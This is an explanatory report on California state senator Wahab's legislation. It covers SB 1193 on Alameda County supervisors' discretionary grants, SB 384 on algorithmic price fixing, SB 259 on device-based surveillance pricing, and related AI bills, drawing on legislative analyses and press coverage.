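In February 2026, while the task force was meeting, Wahab opened a second dispute with the same county by introducing SB 1193, which sets rules for the public money that each of Alameda County's five supervisors can direct to nonprofits and other groups. The supervisors had given out $51 million this way in seven years without competitive bidding, according to San Francisco Chronicle reporting quoted in the Assembly Committee on Local Government's *SB 1193 (Wahab)* (2026). Some of the money came from a program that lets supervisors save unspent office funds and give them away later.

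Wahab modeled the bill on a 2024 law for Orange County, where a supervisor had gone to prison over a bribery scheme that cost the county more than $10 million. Alameda County had no comparable scandal. Wahab relied heavily on a 2016–17 civil grand jury report, which found that large sums had gone to nonprofits without written contracts. It also found that a county employee involved in funding decisions had co-founded an organization that received money.

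The supervisors voted unanimously in April to oppose the bill, as Russell (2026), in *AlCo supervisors clash with state Sen. Wahab over bill targeting spending transparency*, reported. They had several objections:

- The county had disputed many of the grand jury's findings, and four of the five supervisors had joined the board since then.
- The board already approved these grants at public meetings by a four-fifths vote.
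- The bill singled out one of California's 58 counties and interfered with local self-government.

Supervisor David Haubert also called it "political retribution," according to Piedmont Exedra's *Alameda County supes weigh legal action in wake of new law*. Hernandez, Wahab's opponent for Congress, worked as an aide in Haubert's office and had endorsements from three supervisors. Wahab denied that retribution was her motive. The timing gave both sides a political interest in the fight, but it isn't evidence of whether the rules are good.

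The county had a fair point about the voting rule, since SB 1193 requires only a simple majority of three votes and the county's own policy already required four. More importantly, the bill requires the county to publish a log of the grants every quarter and the board to consider grants at regular meetings, separately from the routine items it passes together. It also bars supervisors seeking re-election from putting grants for their own districts on the agenda in the 90 days before the election.

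That ban would have affected nearly $150,000 from one supervisor's office and nearly $60,000 from another's before the June 2026 primary, according to Pleasanton Weekly (2026). Supervisor Nate Miley, who led the opposition with Haubert, told the paper that the law would mean extra work but probably wouldn't change the board's practices dramatically. He objected mainly to the state's claim of authority.

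The committee's analysis also questioned whether an old grand jury report justified stricter rules for one county, but the bill passed both chambers without a "no" vote. The Senate passed it 37–0 in May, and the Assembly's local government committee passed it 9–0 in July. Newsom signed it on August 27, five days before Wahab left the Senate. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Oakland Voices' *New law places limits on Alameda County supervisors' discretionary grants*. In early September, the supervisors were planning to ask their lawyers about suing the state.

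Disclosure makes such grants easier to question but doesn't limit them, and Orange County's experience suggests its effect on spending may be modest. The county's law took effect at the start of 2025, and in 2026 a grand jury there was still criticizing the growth of supervisors' discretionary spending.

### How many bills became law?

CalMatters Digital Democracy's profile of Wahab counts 49 bills that she introduced in the latest session, of which 30 passed, 3 failed and 16 were pending. The count is undated, but the profile gives her age as 39, so it dates from January 11, 2026, or later. The number of pending bills suggests that the session hadn't finished. The count leaves out her first two years in the Senate.

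The 30 bills aren't necessarily 30 laws, because the profile doesn't say how many the governor signed. SB 403 passed both chambers too.

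## What did Wahab propose on pricing algorithms and AI?

In February 2025, Wahab introduced the two pricing-software bills in her affordability package. SB 384 was about algorithmic price fixing, in which competitors coordinate their prices through shared software. SB 259 was about surveillance pricing, in which a company uses data about a customer or their device to set that customer's price. Both passed the Senate easily, but neither became law as a pricing bill.

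### What SB 384 would have banned

California's main antitrust law, the Cartwright Act of 1907, already barred competitors from agreeing to fix prices. Prosecutors must prove that an agreement existed, but they can use circumstantial evidence. Similar prices alone aren't enough, because two gas stations on the same corner may match prices just by reading each other's signs.

Shared software makes an agreement harder to prove. The best-known example is RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. It collects private lease and occupancy data from many property managers and feeds it into a common algorithm, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Preventing Algorithmic Price Fixing Act* (2025). The landlords never have to talk to each other. The U.S. Justice Department and several states, including California, sued RealPage under existing law, but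 Wahab wanted a rule that didn't depend on proving an agreement.

SB 384 looked at the software and its data instead. Under the last version, from July 17, 2025, which appears in CalMatters' *SB 384* (2025), a person would have broken the law only if all of these were true:

- The person sold, licensed, provided or used a price-setting algorithm. This meant any software, including AI, that processed competitors' nonpublic data to produce a pricing or rental strategy.
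- The person intended or reasonably expected two or more competitors in the same market to use it.
- The person knew, or should have known, that it processed competitors' confidential and sensitive information. Data more than a year old didn't count.
- The algorithm used that information to set the price or supply of a good or service, or the rent or occupancy level of rental property.

Both the software vendor and its customers could be liable. The Attorney General and local prosecutors could sue them, but private citizens couldn't. The maximum penalty was $1,000 per violation, counted per customer using the software for a vendor and per calendar month of use for a customer. A court could also order either to stop, pay actual damages or return the money.

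### Two landlords and one vendor

Suppose Ana and Ben, who have never met, each own 100 apartments on the same street in Hayward. Every month, both send their current rents and vacancies to the same software vendor, which combines the figures and recommends a rent to each.

The vendor would have broken the law by licensing the software to competitors while knowing that it used their private data. With two customers, the vendor could owe up to $2,000. Ana and Ben would also have broken the law by using the software if they knew, or should have known, where its data came from. After a year, each could owe up to $12,000. The prosecutor wouldn't have to show that they had agreed on anything or that rents had gone up.

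Ana would have had a defense if she had taken reasonable care to check the software, including getting the vendor's written assurance that it didn't use competitors' confidential data. But she was sending in her own private figures every month, so she had an obvious reason to wonder whether Ben was doing the same.

The bill would still have let Ana use software that read only advertised rents or her own records. She and Ben could also have shared software that used both landlords' private rents from two years earlier.

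The penalties look small compared with the possible gains. A 2024 White House report, quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, estimated that anticompetitive pricing cost renters an average of $70 a month in buildings that used these algorithms. On Ana's 100 apartments, that would be $7,000 a month, compared with a maximum penalty of $1,000. Damages and restitution could cost her much more, but the prosecutor would then have to work out how much of the rent was due to the software.

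### How the bill changed

Wahab amended SB 384 four times.

| Version (2025) | Main changes |
|---|---|
| February 14 | Banned businesses from setting prices with algorithms that built pricing models from market data, including public data |
| April 8 | Limited the ban to nonpublic data from two or more sellers, and added rents |
| April 24 | Extended the ban to software vendors, added a defense for sellers who had checked the software, and defined a violation |
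| June 26 | Required intent that competitors use the software, and that the person knew or should have known about the data |
| July 17 | Added "reasonable expectation" as an alternative to intent, excluded data more than a year old, and made the defense easier to prove but available only to users |

The February text was so broad that, read literally, it would have stopped a shop from using software to match its rivals' advertised prices. Later versions had much narrower provisions on data and knowledge but covered more people. Adding vendors was probably the most important expansion, since one vendor can supply thousands of landlords.

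The Senate passed the April 24 version by 28–10 on June 3, before Wahab added the requirements about intent and knowledge.

### The Chamber of Commerce's objections

The California Chamber of Commerce led the opposition. In its April 2 letter, *SB 384 (Wahab) Preventing Algorithmic Price Fixing Act* (2025), it argued that the bill "regulates the technology itself rather than its misuse." Businesses have always watched competitors' public prices, and the Chamber saw no reason to let a person do this but not a program. It also said that small businesses rely on automated pricing to compete with large ones, and that the bill set penalties "per violation" without defining a violation.

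These were fair criticisms of the February text, and Wahab acted on several of them. She took out public data six days after the letter's date and defined a violation later that month. Opponents then asked her to consider whether sellers knew what data their software used. In June she partly agreed, adopting a "should have known" standard, which is easier to meet than actual knowledge.

The Chamber's coalition still opposed the bill, arguing mainly that collusion is illegal whether people or computers carry it out. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Preventing Algorithmic Price Fixing Act* (2025) unintentionally gives this argument some support. It quotes Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting head of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), who suggested replacing the word "algorithm" with "a guy named Bob." If Bob can't legally collect every company's confidential pricing plans and tell them all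 what to charge, an algorithm probably can't either. But if existing law already prohibits this conduct, it's less obvious why California needed SB 384.

The supporters' best answer was that existing law is slow and uncertain. Antitrust laws use broad terms, so it can take years of litigation to prove a particular practice illegal, and consumers keep paying higher prices in the meantime. Oakland Privacy, which supported the bill, accepted that the bill largely restated the law on price fixing, but wanted it to be explicit that price fixing with a machine is still illegal.

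In 2024, a federal judge dismissed a lawsuit against Las Vegas hotels that used the same pricing software, partly because the customers suing hadn't adequately alleged that the hotels agreed to follow the software's recommendations. Wahab's SB 384 would have removed the need to prove an agreement. But the bill might not have helped these customers, because the judge also found that the recommendations relied on public information, which SB 384 allowed.

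### Three overlapping bills, and the end of SB 384

Three other bills in the same session covered much of the same ground. (One Assembly analysis lists SB 295 as Wahab's, but Melissa Hurtado wrote it.)

| Bill | Author | Main difference from SB 384 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 52 | Sasha Renée Pérez | Covered only rental housing, and let private citizens sue |
| SB 295 | Melissa Hurtado | Had a similar scope, but penalties of up to $25,000 per violation |
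| AB 325 | Cecilia Aguiar-Curry | Changed the Cartwright Act itself, and focused on conspiracy and coercion |

SB 384 passed two Assembly policy committees in July and then went to the Assembly Appropriations Committee. The Justice Department expected to spend $371,000 on enforcement in the first year and $650,000 a year after that, according to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 384 (Wahab)* (2025). Insurers have exemptions from antitrust law that let them share certain data, and the state's Department of Insurance said the bill would "upend existing law and industry practice."

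On August 29, 2025, the committee held the bill on its suspense file, so the full Assembly never voted on it. Wahab sat on both Senate committees that had passed the bill, Judiciary and Appropriations, but had no vote in the Assembly. We can only guess at the committee's reasons. The cost was small for California, so industry opposition and overlap with other bills may have mattered more.

SB 295 also failed, in September, according to CalMatters' *SB 295* (2025). AB 325 became law and took effect on January 1, 2026, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*, but it doesn't fully replace Wahab's bill. As the Assembly Committee on Appropriations described it in August 2025, AB 325 applied to people who used or distributed a shared algorithm to further a price-fixing conspiracy. A prosecutor would still have trouble with Ana and Ben, who never conspired in any ordinary sense.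 But AB 325 also changed what a plaintiff has to allege for an antitrust case to proceed, which may help with cases like theirs.

### What SB 259 would have banned

Wahab said companies were "using our own phones and computers against us." She gave a low battery, the type of browser and the customer's neighborhood as examples of things that shouldn't determine a price. The July 2025 version, described in the Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *Fair Online Pricing Act* (2025), would have stopped a business from offering a price through someone's device if the price depended even partly on:

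- the hardware or its condition, such as the device's age or battery level
- the presence or absence of particular software
- the device's location, with exceptions for legitimate differences in cost or demand, real-time surcharges on services such as rides, and local taxes and fees

Wahab's SB 259 would have barred a ride app from charging someone more because her phone battery was low or because she had no rival ride app on her phone. If two people on the same corner requested the same ride at the same moment, the app could not have offered one a $20 fare and charged the other $24 on the grounds that her battery was at 5% and she probably couldn't wait for a better price. It could still have charged both of them $30 if it was raining and lots of people nearby wanted rides.

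The ban would have applied to lower prices as well as higher ones. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, pointed out that a retailer might want to offer discounts to people with cheap or old phones, who often have less money. SB 259 would have allowed a discount only if everyone could get it on the same terms and it didn't depend on device data.

Customers could still get prices based on information they chose to enter. A travel site could offer a discount to anyone who selected Sacramento as their departure airport, but it could not offer one based on phone data showing that a customer was in Sacramento.

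SB 259 had no penalties of its own. Prosecutors and injured customers would have sued under California's existing Unfair Competition Law. But a rider sees only her own fare, so she would rarely know that she had a case. An early version of the bill required companies to link to the data behind each price. In April, Wahab agreed to replace the link with a short notice that an algorithm had generated the price, and the July version required neither. Losing the disclosure rule may have weakened the bill more than any of the exceptions did.

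### How good was the evidence?

The legislative analyses of SB 259 cite many examples of companies charging people different prices, including several in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Fair Online Pricing Act* (2025). Some involve practices that the bill wouldn't have stopped. The last column below shows how the July text would apply to each example.

| Company | Reported practice | Would SB 259 have banned it? |
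|---|---|---|
| Target | Its app raised the price of a television by $100 when the customer was in a Target parking lot | Probably, unless Target could justify a different price at the store |
| Hotel booking sites | Bay Area users saw prices up to $500 higher than users elsewhere | Yes, if the sites used device location |
| United Airlines | A ticket cost less in the app than on a desktop computer | Probably |
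| Princeton Review | Test preparation cost $6,600 to $8,400 depending on ZIP code | No, if customers typed in the ZIP code themselves |
| Orbitz | Mac users saw expensive hotels more prominently | No, because the bill covered prices and not the order of results |
| Uber | Critics accused it of charging more when a phone battery was low | Yes, if true |

The battery example has the weakest evidence. The committee cites a Vice article for the accusation against Uber, and none of the analyses documents a company that set prices based on battery life. Senate committee staff thought the bill's opponents seemed to confirm that companies use device data, including battery life, when they said companies would have to "overhaul their pricing models." But those companies may have been worried only about losing location data.

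The evidence on location is better. Target paid $5 million to settle a case over its app, although the settlement also shows that existing consumer law can sometimes deal with the problem. The California Legislature's *SB 259 (Wahab)* (2025), the analysis for the full Assembly, is more careful than the committee reports and describes the extent of surveillance pricing as uncertain. It cites an FTC finding that at least 250 businesses had adopted technology capable of surveillance pricing, but that figure doesn't show how many used it for that purpose.

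If companies rarely use battery levels to set prices, a ban would affect them very little. This argument is weaker for location, which companies have many ordinary reasons to use. The Chamber of Commerce focused on that part of the bill and argued that lawmakers couldn't list every legitimate use in advance.

### How SB 259 became an election law

The Senate passed SB 259 by 30–9 on May 28, 2025. Steven Choi was the only Republican who voted for it. The bill then cleared two Assembly committees, but on September 12 Aguiar-Curry had it moved to the inactive file, where bills wait without a vote.

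It stayed there for eleven months. On August 20, 2026, the Assembly replaced the entire text with a measure on mail ballots, according to LegiScan's *CA SB259* (2026). The new version made it a crime for someone in charge of a mail ballot to interfere with its delivery to a voter. Newsom signed it on September 19, after Wahab had moved to Congress. Bill trackers therefore list Wahab's SB 259 as passed, although the law does not address pricing.

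Wahab also supported another bill to restrict surveillance pricing, Assemblymember Chris Ward's AB 2564. LegiScan's *CA AB2564* (2026) lists her as a sponsor. The bill passed the Senate 22–14 on August 31, 2026, the last day of the session. The Assembly then missed the midnight deadline to accept the Senate's changes, according to Gizmodo's *California's Surveillance Pricing Bill Misses Deadline to Advance to Gov. Newsom's Desk*.

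### AI beyond pricing

SB 384 explicitly covered AI, but it was mostly about sharing data. It would have treated an advanced AI model and a simple formula the same way if both used competitors' confidential figures.

SB 384 therefore didn't cover a problem more specific to AI. The Senate Judiciary Committee cites research by the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues on pricing programs that learn by trial and error. Researchers worry that such programs could learn to keep prices high without any instruction to collude. Suppose Ana and Ben bought separate programs that looked only at advertised rents, and both programs learned that undercutting the other didn't pay off. Their tenants could pay as much as under a price-fixing agreement, but SB 384 wouldn't have applied.

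Another senator, Jerry McNerney, wrote the main bills on AI at work, which covered automated decision systems. This is software that scores, classifies or recommends to help make decisions about people. Newsom vetoed the first bill, SB 7, in 2025. The second, SB 947, became law on September 30, 2026, four weeks after Wahab left the Senate. From July 2027 it will limit how employers can use these systems, according to CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). An employer that relies mainly on such a system to discipline or fire someone will have to notify that person in writing and, on request, describe the data it used.

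The Legislature also debated safety rules for the most powerful AI models in two bills by Scott Wiener, SB 1047 in 2024 and SB 53 in 2025. Wahab's pricing bills are poor evidence of her views on AI in hiring or the risks of advanced models, because a legislator can want to stop landlords from sharing rent data through software and still take almost any position on those subjects.
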